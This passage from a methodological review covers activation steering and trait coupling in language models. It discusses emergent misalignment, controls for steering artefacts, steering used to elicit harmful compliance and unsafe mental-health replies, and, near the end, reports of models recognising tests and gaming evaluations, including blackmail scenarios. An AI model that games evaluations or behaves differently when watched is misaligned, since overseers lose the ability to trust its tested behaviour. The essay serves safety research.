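Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more misalignment than the sum of the four separate effects. This result is easier to interpret. Someone who gives bad advice about everything is more likely to be malicious than someone who gives bad advice about one subject, who may be ignorant of it.

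Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found signs that the pattern exists before the narrow training, since a model's activations on a question at that point predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose a fixed set of features that control misalignment and discouraged training from strengthening them, which reduced misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data.

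The change may also be broad because behaving badly in general is easier to learn than behaving badly only in medicine, an explanation that doesn't require a character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) shows that a model can learn the bad behaviour in just one area if training also penalises it for departing from its original predictions. Without that penalty, training finds the general solution, which fits the data better and is less sensitive to small disturbances. The two explanations are compatible, since a ready-made malicious character would help explain why the general solution is easy to find.

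Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. On the whole-character view, this may be because a villainous answer in a dialogue is evidence about the Assistant's character, unlike a story about a villain. The phrasing of model-written text could also explain the difference.

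The effect may be less stable than early results implied. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to undo it, which suggested that the old character was still present and easy to restore. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly quick recovery, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for the broad spread is still contested, and that misalignment rates can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

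### Habits that post-training taught together

Post-training could link traits that were separate. For example, if raters prefer answers that are both warm and agreeable, training on their ratings will strengthen both traits, and a model may never learn to be warm while disagreeing. OpenAI attributed part of the flattery in its GPT-4o update to a signal from users' ratings, which is consistent with this explanation.

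This has the most evidence against it as a general explanation. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base version of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on insecure code, and it became misaligned too. (A base model trained this way answers everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task, where insecure code and a malicious answer are hard to tell apart.) Wang and colleagues found the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. The Assistant Axis and the directions for evil and sycophancy also appear before post-training.

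Post-training still affects how strongly traits move together. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of example answers, models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features of the helpful assistant work against emergent misalignment, and Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training weakens features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant. A well-established default character may therefore keep some traits from changing when another is pushed.

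### Which explanation fits best?

Of the four explanations, whole-character inference accounts for the widest range of results. It alone explains all three of these findings: a user's request for insecure code prevents the spread, the same structure appears in base models, and the Big Five traits mostly move together as if the model were becoming a nicer or nastier person.

Its weakness is that a story about a character can be made to fit almost any coupling afterwards. When Bhandari and colleagues pushed conscientiousness with perpendicular vectors, extraversion fell by 1.1 points in Llama and rose by 0.7 in Ministral. A diligent person could be quiet or confident, so the explanation fits both results but predicted neither. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that pushing a model to agree with false claims barely changed how much it praised the user, which is also hard to explain this way because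 a flatterer in a story would do both.

Trait vectors do overlap, and the cosine between two of them can be a useful warning of a cross-effect, as it was for refusal. But removing the overlap leaves most of the cross-effect, so overlap can't be the main way traits affect each other. Superposition is the least tested of the four explanations. It is most plausible for links between traits that make no sense as part of one character, such as the drop in harmful compliance when Li and colleagues steered models towards coordinating with other AIs.

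All four could contribute to the same link. A model might learn from its pretraining text that warm people tend to agree, store warmth and agreement in nearby directions, and then be rewarded for showing both. To find out how much the rewards add, researchers could post-train two copies of the same base model, rewarding one for warmth in general and the other for warmly correcting users' mistakes. If pushing warmth made both models equally sycophantic, the link would probably come from pretraining. None of these studies has made that comparison.

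## How can a real coupling be told from an artefact?

All four explanations apply only if the traits really are linked inside the model. But a push on one trait may also change the score for another because of the size of the push, something unintended in the vector, or a flaw in the scoring.

### Pushing too hard

A model's later layers are trained on the activations that its earlier layers normally produce, which fill only a small part of activation space. A small push along a trait vector leaves an activation in or near this region, but a large push may move it well outside the range that occurred in training. The later layers' output may then have little to do with the trait.

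Xu and colleagues express this as a formula. They assume that the later layers read an activation less reliably the further it lies from the familiar region. They therefore multiply the effect of steering by a validity factor, D, which is 1 when the layers work normally and falls towards 0 as they stop working:

preference for the trait = (a × m + c) × D(m) + b

D(m) = 1 / [1 + (m − m₀)² / L]^p

Here m is the steering strength, a is the effect of each unit of strength, and b and c set the starting level. The activation is closest to the familiar region at strength m₀. L sets how far a push can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Pushes up and down each have their own m₀, L and p.

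Suppose, using invented values, that a and p are 1, L is 16, and the other terms are zero. Strengths of 1, 4 and 16 then give preferences of 0.94, 2 and 0.94. Validity falls from 0.94 at a strength of 1 to 0.06 at 16, where the model can barely produce a sensible answer. An experimenter who tried only 1 and 16 would see equal preferences and conclude that strength makes no difference.

The formula fits the measured responses of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B with an R² above 0.95 in most settings. It fits scaled-up weight changes about as well as steering vectors, so exaggerating a trait through fine-tuning doesn't avoid the problem. But each preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, and the formula uses steering strength to estimate the distance from the familiar region instead of measuring it. The close fit is therefore better evidence for the shape of the response than for its cause.

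In Bas and Novak's tests, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance to the user's question averaged 44 under steering and about 80 under prompting. Low relevance matters as much as low coherence in a test of cross-effects. If a user asks for something dangerous and the model writes about how much it loves people, it has neither refused nor helped.

Broken answers can look like a change in another trait. When Zhong and Li steered a model towards a compliant persona, more than half of its answers were unusable, so counting everything except a refusal as compliance would have greatly overstated the harm. A safer scoring system has a third category for unusable answers. Discarding them is risky because the remaining questions may be easier, so an experimenter who does this has to compare the steered and unsteered models on those same questions.

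### Trying a range of strengths

In Bas and Novak's tests, which used strengths from 1 to 20, trait scores typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, though a few traits, mostly to do with formatting, kept rising. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and were close to zero at the highest strengths. The usable range also depended on the data, so no single strength is safe for every vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples stayed usable at higher strengths.

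Cross-effects can also change direction as a trait gets stronger. In Claude, moderate anger increased blackmail but strong anger reduced it. This table uses invented data to show how testing a trait at several strengths helps to distinguish a coupling from damage.

| Strength of warmth vector (invented data) | Warmth | Sycophancy | Refusal of harmful requests | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 35 | 22 | 90 | 91 |
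| 0 | 50 | 30 | 90 | 92 |
| 1 | 65 | 38 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 78 | 45 | 87 | 83 |
| 4 | 84 | 48 | 65 | 58 |
| 8 | 35 | 20 | 20 | 12 |

The full sweep suggests that sycophancy is coupled to warmth. Sycophancy rises with warmth from the smallest push, falls when warmth falls, and changes by about half a point for every point of warmth up to a strength of 4. Coherence is still high when the change begins. Refusal hardly moves until coherence drops, so its fall is more likely to come from damage to the model. An experimenter who tested only a strength of 8 would conclude instead that the vector makes the model colder, less sycophantic and less cautious.

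Comparing cross-effects with the change in the target trait is more informative than comparing them with the strength setting, because the same setting can change traits by different amounts for different vectors. A real cross-effect may fail to reverse under a negative push if the other trait is already at the bottom of its scale, or if the push doesn't reduce the target trait, as happened with altruism.

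Weak pushes can mislead as well. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards and away from social events in its stories, using six strengths and 100 matched runs per condition. Compared with no steering, the effect was clear in both directions only at strengths of 16 and 32. At 4, the effects looked real individually but narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. A sweep therefore needs strengths high enough to move the target trait and enough smaller steps to show where the damage begins.

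Repeating the sweep with a second measure of each trait also helps, because two measures of the same trait can move in opposite directions, as they did for harmful compliance in the tests by Tang and colleagues.

### Comparing with random vectors

Adding a random vector of the same length as the trait vector, at the same layer and strength, shows how much change any disturbance of that size would cause. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov et al., 2025) reported that even random directions can weaken a model's safety.

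The size of the effect from random directions varies widely. In the OLMo experiment, a random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 at 32. The intended directions had much larger effects at a strength of 32, raising the share by 34 points and lowering it by 25 relative to the random direction. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies when models decline to answer, random directions caused no systematic change, although this comparison used only one run.

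Strength may explain part of the difference. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested three random directions. None changed the results while the push was shorter than the activation. At a strength where the push was longer, one of the three partly broke the model's refusals and led to wrong answers on 16 of 30 questions, an effect that a test with only one random direction could have missed.

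Random vectors can also be too weak a control. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, estimated how sharply a model's behaviour responds to small changes in different directions. The ratio between the most and least sensitive directions ranged from 50 to more than 3,700. A random vector spreads its length over thousands of directions, so little of it lies along the few sensitive ones. A trait vector comes from real activations, and more of its length may lie along those sensitive directions.

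A shuffled-label control deals with part of this problem. The experimenter builds a second vector from the same examples as the trait vector, but assigns the labels "shows the trait" and "doesn't show it" at random. This vector reflects ordinary variation between the examples but not the trait. In the study of confabulation and refusal, neither the shuffled-label vector nor the random directions had any effect at the lower strength.

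### A worked example

In the invented table, refusal fell by 25 points at a strength of 4, from 90% to 65%. Suppose the experimenter tests whether damage alone explains this fall by adding 20 random vectors of the same length, one at a time, at the same layer and strength. On average, they lower refusal by 11 points, with a standard deviation of 6. If the effects of disturbance and warmth add together, warmth accounts for the remaining 14 points.

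The next step is to check how often a random vector would do as much as the warmth vector:

p = (1 + number of random vectors with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random vectors)

The 1s count the warmth vector itself. If it beats all 20 random vectors, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With fewer than 19 random vectors, the result could not have reached this threshold however large the effect was.

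The experimenter needs to know whether a single random vector could plausibly have such a large effect, so the excess of 14 points should be compared with the random vectors' standard deviation of 6. The excess is about 2.3 standard deviations. Comparing it with the uncertainty in the random vectors' average, which is only 6/√20, or about 1.3 points, would make the result look overwhelming but would show only that the warmth vector differs from the average random vector. The choice of questions adds further uncertainty. With 200 separate requests in each condition, the standard error of the 25-point fall would be about 4 points.

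The threshold for significance has to be stricter if the experimenter also measures other traits. With ten independent traits and a threshold of 0.05 for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of traits, which gives 0.005. The smallest possible p-value from N random vectors is 1/(N + 1), so the experimenter needs at least 199 vectors to reach that threshold. At the speed reported by Zeng and colleagues, testing that many at one layer and one strength would take roughly 64 hours of processor time for each trait measured.

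A method that takes less compute compares the result with the largest effect that chance produces across all the traits. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used such thresholds to study language models that grade essays. In the warmth example, the experimenter would measure each random vector's effect on every trait in standard deviations and keep only the largest. The warmth vector's effect would have to exceed these largest effects, and 20 random vectors could be enough for all ten traits.

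This saves computing time but doesn't make the test more lenient. If the random effects follow a normal distribution, an effect of at least 2.3 standard deviations in the same direction occurs about 1% of the time for a given trait, and about 9% of the time for at least one of ten independent traits. The fall in refusal would therefore probably fail the test. It is worth testing again with new questions, but the experimenter shouldn't yet report that warmth makes the model less cautious.

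### Many vectors can fit one trait

Even if a trait vector has clearly larger effects than random vectors, its cross-effects may not come from the trait. Suppose the later layers don't use the second entry of an activation on any question the experimenter asks. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) then change the target trait equally, so the answers can't show which vector is right. If refusal on another set of questions depends only on the second entry, only (1, 1) will change refusal.

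*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a general version of this for pushes small enough that the model responds roughly in proportion. If some directions don't affect the output, a trait has infinitely many equally good steering vectors, because adding any of those directions to one vector gives another that works just as well.

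They also built two vectors each for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in two models. One was the usual difference of means, and the other was the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores under them never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two vectors that have no effect would also give the same scores. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed more than 120 degrees apart but gave similar results, as would be expected if neither had much effect. Adding random perpendicular vectors also made little difference. But the random vectors had a length of 1, and the formula for the trait vectors does not rescale them to that length, so the random additions may have been comparatively small.

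*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides better evidence that different vectors can work equally well. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one prompt type tended to be easy with the others.

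The mathematical argument may matter even more for extreme pushes. A direction that has no effect at a small strength can have one at a large strength, once the model's response is no longer proportional to the push. Two sycophancy vectors could therefore have the same effects at ordinary strengths but affect other traits differently at extreme ones.

The extraction method also affects the direction. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) compared several methods in Gemma 2 9B. Vectors from other kinds of average and from classifiers had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.94 with the difference-of-means vector, while those from three variance-based methods had similarities below 0.3. These differences may help explain why cross-effects varied between steering methods in Siu and colleagues' tests.

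An experimenter can build the vector from at least two sets of examples and with at least two methods. If every version of the warmth vector increases sycophancy, the link is much less likely to come from the peculiarities of one vector. The versions must differ, because two nearly identical vectors provide little more evidence than one.

Braun notes that a vector that works on average may have no effect on some questions and the opposite effect on others. Azizi and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. An average rise of 5 points in sycophancy could mean a small rise on every question, or a large rise on some and a fall on others. Reporting the share of questions that moved each way shows which of these happened.

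### Style and answer format in the vector

A vector can also fail because the examples used to build it differ in more than the trait. Azizi and colleagues built vectors meant to strengthen refusal in three models, but two of the models refused less. Qwen 2.5 7B's refusal rate fell from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 62% to between 24% and 52%.

They then identified the directions in which small changes to the vector most affected the first word of the answer, and subtracted the vector's components along the 15 most sensitive directions. These components made up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length. With the corrected vector, refusal rose to 88–98% in Qwen and 74–76% in Llama.

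An experimenter using the original vector to test how caution affects other traits would have made the model less cautious, and might have reported every coupling backwards. The original and corrected vectors would have looked interchangeable, because their cosine similarity was above 0.97. Checking that the target trait moves in the intended direction would have caught this error, but a smaller impurity in the vector could change other traits without affecting the target.

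Azizi and colleagues think the sensitive components pick up surface features, such as word patterns and answer format. This is plausible, but the improvement from removing those components doesn't prove it. The researchers also built each vector from only 20 pairs of examples, and more pairs might have averaged out much of the problem.

Checking how well the two sets of examples separate can help detect a noisy vector, but not one that systematically mixes two things. Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations in which they knew the true direction of the trait, and their separation ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched this direction. But the other features in the simulation varied in the same way in both sets. If every sycophantic example is also longer than every candid one, the sets will separate very well and the vector will include length.

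To keep length, layout and tone out of a trait vector, the experimenter can match the examples on all three. The experimenter should also test the vector in a format other than the one it was built from, such as free text for a vector built from multiple-choice answers. Adding columns for answer length and formatting to the table of traits takes little work. If a sycophancy vector makes answers 50% longer, the experimenter will then know to check whether length explains the other changes.

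### Judges that see one trait in another

An LLM judge's general impression of an answer may influence its scores for particular traits. This is called a halo effect, and psychologists have long known that human raters show it. It could explain some of the links Bhandari and colleagues found between personality traits, if their judge rated cheerful answers favourably on every trait.

Sunkavalli looked for halo effects in 12 models that graded 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. When a model scored several qualities of an essay in one call, the scores reflected a common impression of the essay. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved the effect. Sunkavalli found no clear evidence that the models were more prone to halo effects than trained human raters, so replacing a model judge with a person wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

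*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its language-model judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects. Each criterion should get a separate call with a blank context, because *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that an earlier score left in the context can affect the next one. Separate calls can't remove halo effects completely, since the judge still reads the same cheerful answer each time.

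The experimenter can test the judge by rewriting some answers to change only one trait. For example, they can make a refusal warmer without weakening it. If the judge then gives it a lower score for caution, part of the measured coupling comes from the judge. Where possible, it is safer to count behaviours, because it takes much less judgement to tell whether a model gives the right answer, or changes it after a user objects, than to rate how sycophantic it sounds.

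Changing judges partway through an experiment can also create an apparent effect. The average scores given by Sunkavalli's judges differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, and switching to a newer version within the same model family shifted the average by up to 133 points. The same version of the judge should therefore score both the steered and unsteered answers. Scoring every answer several times makes the results more stable but doesn't remove the judge's bias.

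Bas and Novak also point out that a judge may score a caricature higher than a subtle, realistic portrayal of the same trait. An extreme push would then appear to produce the trait when it had mainly made the trait easier to spot.

### Questionnaires that don't match behaviour

A personality questionnaire does not need a judge, but it has a worse problem, which is that its scores can change without a matching change in behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* gave 12 post-trained models an agreeable persona, then tested whether the persona could be detected from their questionnaire scores and from their sycophancy, meaning whether they changed an answer to a moral dilemma after hearing that a user disagreed. An agreeableness score one standard deviation higher on the questionnaire multiplied the odds that a model had the persona by about 50. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by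 1.03, which was indistinguishable from no effect.

Questionnaires can also suggest couplings that don't appear in behaviour. Giving models a persona with strong self-control made them describe themselves as more conscientious, less agreeable and less open, which would appear as several large changes in a table of cross-effects based on the questionnaire. But the persona didn't reliably change how many risks the models took in a card game, although people with more self-control usually take fewer.

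Without a persona, only about 24% of the links between self-described traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from studies of people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some larger models did better, and Qwen3 235B matched the expected direction 82% of the time.

Agreeableness and sycophancy may still be related in language models despite these results. Kocielnik and colleagues found that sycophancy scores on this kind of task are unstable, so the task could easily miss a real link. Warmth training also made models more sycophantic about facts.

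### When the model notices the push

Most steering experiments assume that the model can't tell that someone has changed its activations. If it can, it might treat the conversation as a test and become more careful, and the experimenter could mistake this for a coupling between the target trait and caution.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to report whether a vector had been added to their activations and what concept it represented. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms. Before this training, the models detected 0% to 8%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection rates in open models, also without false alarms, and traces the ability to a mechanism that base models lack. How often an ordinary model detects an added vector is therefore unclear, and may depend on the model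 and how the experimenter asks.

Extreme pushes are probably the easiest for a model to detect. In the trained version of Gemma 2 9B, detection was close to zero below a strength of 1 and above 90% at a strength of 2. The same model did not detect 94% of random vectors of equal length. A trait vector could therefore have a larger effect than a random one partly because the model detects it more often, which makes random vectors a poor control for detection. A vector for an unrelated concept, such as a city, would be a better control if the model detected it about as often as the trait vector.

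There is little evidence so far that noticing the steering changes the results. The trained models were no better at resisting it. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, they gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the untrained versions did, partly because strong steering made the untrained versions incoherent while the trained ones remained fluent. Training had also damaged the models in other ways, so they may not show how an ordinary model would respond. For now, experimenters can ask a steered model whether it notices anything unusual, ask the unsteered model the same question, and compare the steered model's other traits at strengths where it does and doesn't notice.

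### Do cleaner vectors reveal a coupling or hide it?

Several new methods are designed to move one trait while disturbing everything else as little as possible. They could remove artefacts, but also the coupling the experimenter is looking for.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the disturbance as

collateral damage = average over other directions f of [f·(x − h)]²

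where h is the original activation, x is the steered one, and both have a length of 1. Nobody can list every direction that means something to a model. They therefore estimate the average from ordinary activations, which makes a change more costly if it lies along a direction that these activations use heavily. Their method fixes how far the activation must turn towards the target direction and then finds the point that meets this requirement with the least damage.

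In Qwen 2.5 14B, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as collateral damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. The researchers also steered models to comply with harmful requests. At the same success rate, their method left models up to 20% more accurate on unrelated tasks than ordinary addition did. This is good evidence that ordinary addition does some avoidable damage.

But if warmth and agreement usually rise together in the model's activations, the method may find an unusual way to increase warmth that leaves agreement almost unchanged. This would show that the model can be warm without agreeing more, but not what happens when a prompt or further training makes it warmer in a more ordinary way.

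The problem is greater with Li and Kasneci's corrected vectors, because their training explicitly rewards preserving refusal. If refusal stays the same with such a vector, the method has worked, but that is little evidence about whether the trait and refusal were coupled before. The separation may also be incomplete. In one test on Qwen 7B, removing one learned direction left the full increase in power-seeking, but removing two cut the increase by more than half. Removing four or eight left most of it, so the pattern is hard to interpret.

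The correction by Azizi and colleagues is better suited to looking for couplings. It removes the components to which the model's first word is most sensitive, regardless of their effect on traits other than the target. If warmth still increases sycophancy after this correction, the removed components can't be the whole cause. If the increase disappears, the result is ambiguous, because those components might have contained a real part of warmth as well as noise.

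Cleaner vectors are most useful when tested alongside the original. If pushing one trait still changes another after a correction that wasn't designed with that effect in mind, the evidence for a coupling is stronger. When a correction designed to remove the effect succeeds, it shows that the two traits can be separated. That is useful to a developer, but it doesn't rule out a coupling in ordinary use.

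### A short list of controls

- Choose the traits, questions and statistical threshold before running the experiment.
- Use at least five strengths, in both directions, and report the target trait, coherence and relevance at each one.
- Count unusable answers separately from refusals and compliance.
- Compare the trait vector with at least 19 random vectors for one planned test, or 199 for ten traits with the simple correction. Add shuffled-label vectors and a vector for an unrelated concept.
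- Repeat the test with vectors from different examples and extraction methods, and report how many questions moved each way.
- Match the examples for length and format, and measure both in the answers.
- Score each trait in a separate call with the same version of the judge, and check the judge against people and edited answers.
- Measure behaviour, using questionnaires only as a supplement.
- Report the results with the original vector even if a cleaned vector has fewer side effects.
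- Check whether the cross-effect also appears when a prompt or fine-tuning changes the trait.

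## Should trait manipulation be a standard red-teaming method?

A trait experiment can include all these controls and still be of little use to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Red-teaming means searching a model for failures before others encounter them. A standard red-teaming method should give the same result when another team repeats it, rank safer models above less safe ones, predict failures that users will encounter, and cost little enough to run on each release.

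### How trait manipulation measures up

Two teams that steer a model with the same weights, vector, strength and questions should get much the same results. But a new release has new weights, so the developer has to rebuild every vector, and an apparent change in the model may come from the new vector instead. Using the same recipe each time doesn't fully solve this. When Azizi and colleagues used one recipe to strengthen refusal in three models, two of them refused less.

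Ranking models is more difficult, because the same steering strength can push some models harder than others. If a warmth vector makes one model more sycophantic than another, the first model may be more fragile, or it may have been pushed harder. Measuring the increase in sycophancy per point of warmth gained helps, but only if the judge scores warmth equally well in both models.

Trait manipulation is weakest as a way to predict how a released model will behave, because no published study seems to have used steering to measure cross-effects before a release and then compared them with what users encountered. Ordinary tests can also mispredict behavior in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable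 real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, so those tests would have overstated the danger.

Computing time is less of a problem. Zeng and colleagues reported 9.6 processor-hours per trait, so testing 53 traits in an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 500 hours. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many different requests. Trait tests on a model the size of GPT-5.6 would take far more than 500 hours, and random-vector controls would multiply that time, but a large developer could probably still run them.

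### Simulating harmful conversations

Some harm to users builds up over a long conversation, which makes it slow to study. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, tried to produce harmful conversations on demand by pushing as many as eight traits at once. The traits came from earlier research on how chatbots fail people in a crisis, and include minimising distress, reinforcing paranoia, romanticising loss, and validating feelings without offering guidance.

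Single vectors at a strength of 2 already made the models incoherent, so adding eight would have been worse. Chia and colleagues therefore ran 500 prompts through each model and found the directions along which its activations varied most. They kept only the part of each trait vector that lay within the space of those directions:

projected v = Bᵀ(Bv)

The rows of B are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the rest. For example, if a model's activations varied only in their first two entries, the vector (2, 1, 3) would become (2, 1, 0). This is meant to keep the model close to states it normally reaches. Chia and colleagues tried 43 settings, varying the strength and the number of directions, and chose two versions of each model, one for coherence and one for strong traits.

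They tested these versions on 112 conversations of 20 turns, taken from real messages about mental health. A judge model rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the average safety score, with coherence out of 100 in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | Chosen for coherence | Chosen for strong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 3.7 (93) | 2.6 (81) | 1.8 (42) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 (95) | 3.0 (92) | 2.3 (84) |
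| Qwen 3 14B | 4.6 (98) | 2.4 (78) | 1.8 (63) |

The most convincing result comes from the coherent version of Llama, which lost more than a point of safety and only three points of coherence. The strong version of the smallest model is much weaker evidence, since a muddled reply to someone in crisis is unsafe whatever its character. Oddly, the version of Qwen 3 14B chosen for strong traits scored lower than the coherent version on all seven traits that Chia and colleagues pushed in it, yet its replies were less safe. The extra harm probably came from something other than those traits.

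These scores also show why steered models are hard to rank. Qwen 3 14B was the safest model before steering and tied for least safe afterwards, but each model had its own settings, so the drop doesn't show that it is the most fragile.

Safety scores fell after the second turn, which Chia and colleagues describe as a cumulative effect. But they made each "conversation" by splitting one person's message into sentences, so the user never reacted to what the model said. The test therefore can't capture how a conversation changes when a person becomes more despairing after a bad reply, or leaves.

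The more useful finding came from a routine safety test, in which Chia and colleagues gave the steered models 520 openly harmful requests. The share of unsafe answers was below 1.4% in every steered model, and in Llama it fell from 5.4% to under 1%. A developer who checked only whether these models refused such requests would have passed them all, including those that romanticised loss with people in distress. Developers can therefore use steered models to check their usual evaluations, because they already know what is wrong with each model and can see whether the evaluations detect it.

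Chia and colleagues also used the steered models to develop protective system prompts. Their best prompt raised the safety score of a steered version of Llama from 2.43 to 2.88 in 60 conversations, while three generic safety prompts scored between 2.38 and 2.66. The gain is modest, since unsteered Llama scored 4.1. It also doesn't show that the prompt would help a model that had drifted into bad behaviour without steering.

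### Estimating failures too rare to see

Steering can also help measure how often an unsteered model fails. If a model fails once in a million answers and gives a million answers a day, users will see a failure about once a day, but a tester who samples a few answers per question will almost never see one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B generated one answer per request by picking the most likely token at each step, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%, so models that look equally safe on one answer can differ on rare failures.

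Drawing 10,000 answers per request is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead steer the model so that failures become common, sample from the steered model, and correct for the steering afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling:

probability of failure ≈ (1/k) Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Here k is the number of answers sampled from the steered model. For each answer x, q(x) is the probability that the steered model would write it, p(x) is the probability that the unsteered model would, and h(x) is 1 if a judge marks the answer as a failure and 0 if not. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the experimenter can find p(x) by running the answer through the unsteered model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

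Suppose that a model can give only three answers to a request.

| Answer (invented data) | Unsteered probability, p | Steered probability, q | p / q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9990 | 0.48 | not needed |
| Harmful answer A | 0.0008 | 0.32 | 0.0025 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.0002 | 0.20 | 0.0010 |

The true probability of a harmful answer is 0.0008 + 0.0002 = 0.001. With 100 answers from the unsteered model, there is a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answer at all. With 100 answers from the steered model, the experimenter should see about 32 of A and 20 of B, and the estimate is

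(32 × 0.0025 + 20 × 0.0010) / 100 = 0.001

Luck matters much less now. If the sample happened to contain 35 of A and 17 of B, the estimate would still be about 0.00105.

The correction works only if the steered model also produces the kinds of failure the unsteered model would. Very strong steering makes failures common, but most are unlike the unsteered model's. The relevant failures become rare again, and a single one with a large weight can distort the estimate. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blend the steered model's token probabilities with the unsteered model's, then switch to the unsteered model after the first few tokens. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switch point using a tenth of the requests.

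The method's estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 leading questions for each trait. It reduced sampling most for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

There are two reasons to be careful with the smallest estimates. Angell and colleagues left out of the comparison any request that had produced no failure in 10,000 ordinary samples, so nothing confirms estimates as small as Phi-4's on one request, about 5 in a trillion. Errors by the judge matter even more. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one.

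Small changes in wording also greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. For one request to Qwen, the probability rose from 0.0002 to 0.45 with the worst rewording. An estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond when users ask for the same thing in their own words.

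To forecast the worst case over many prompts, they calculated

probability that at least one of n prompts has a risk above τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

where F(τ) is the share of prompts whose risk is τ or less. If 1% of prompts exceed the threshold, the chance of meeting at least one among 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the other 70% well. But Angell and colleagues split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request appeared in both groups in different words. Predicting what new users will ask is much harder.

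This method is the best answer so far to the worry that extreme settings never occur in use. Its reweighting converts the results back to normal conditions, as engineers do with tests at raised temperatures. Answers that the unsteered model would hardly ever write get almost no weight. The method estimates how often the unsteered model fails, which doesn't depend on the steered model's other traits, so it doesn't measure couplings between traits.

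### What developers and evaluators do now

Anthropic has used steering in pre-release tests, mainly to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Machine Herald (2026), a news site, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this awareness in about 13% of cases before its 2025 release, and that Anthropic steered the model to suppress the awareness. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar test of Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic also looked for awareness the model never stated.

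A team at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the method on GLM-5, an open model, using a blackmail scenario. According to gentic.news, the team concluded that Anthropic's experiments had probably revealed real gaming of evaluations, but that the effects didn't rise steadily with steering strength and may not have been specific to evaluation awareness. The team advised caution about safety claims based on steering and recommended studying how vectors with unrelated meanings affect a model.

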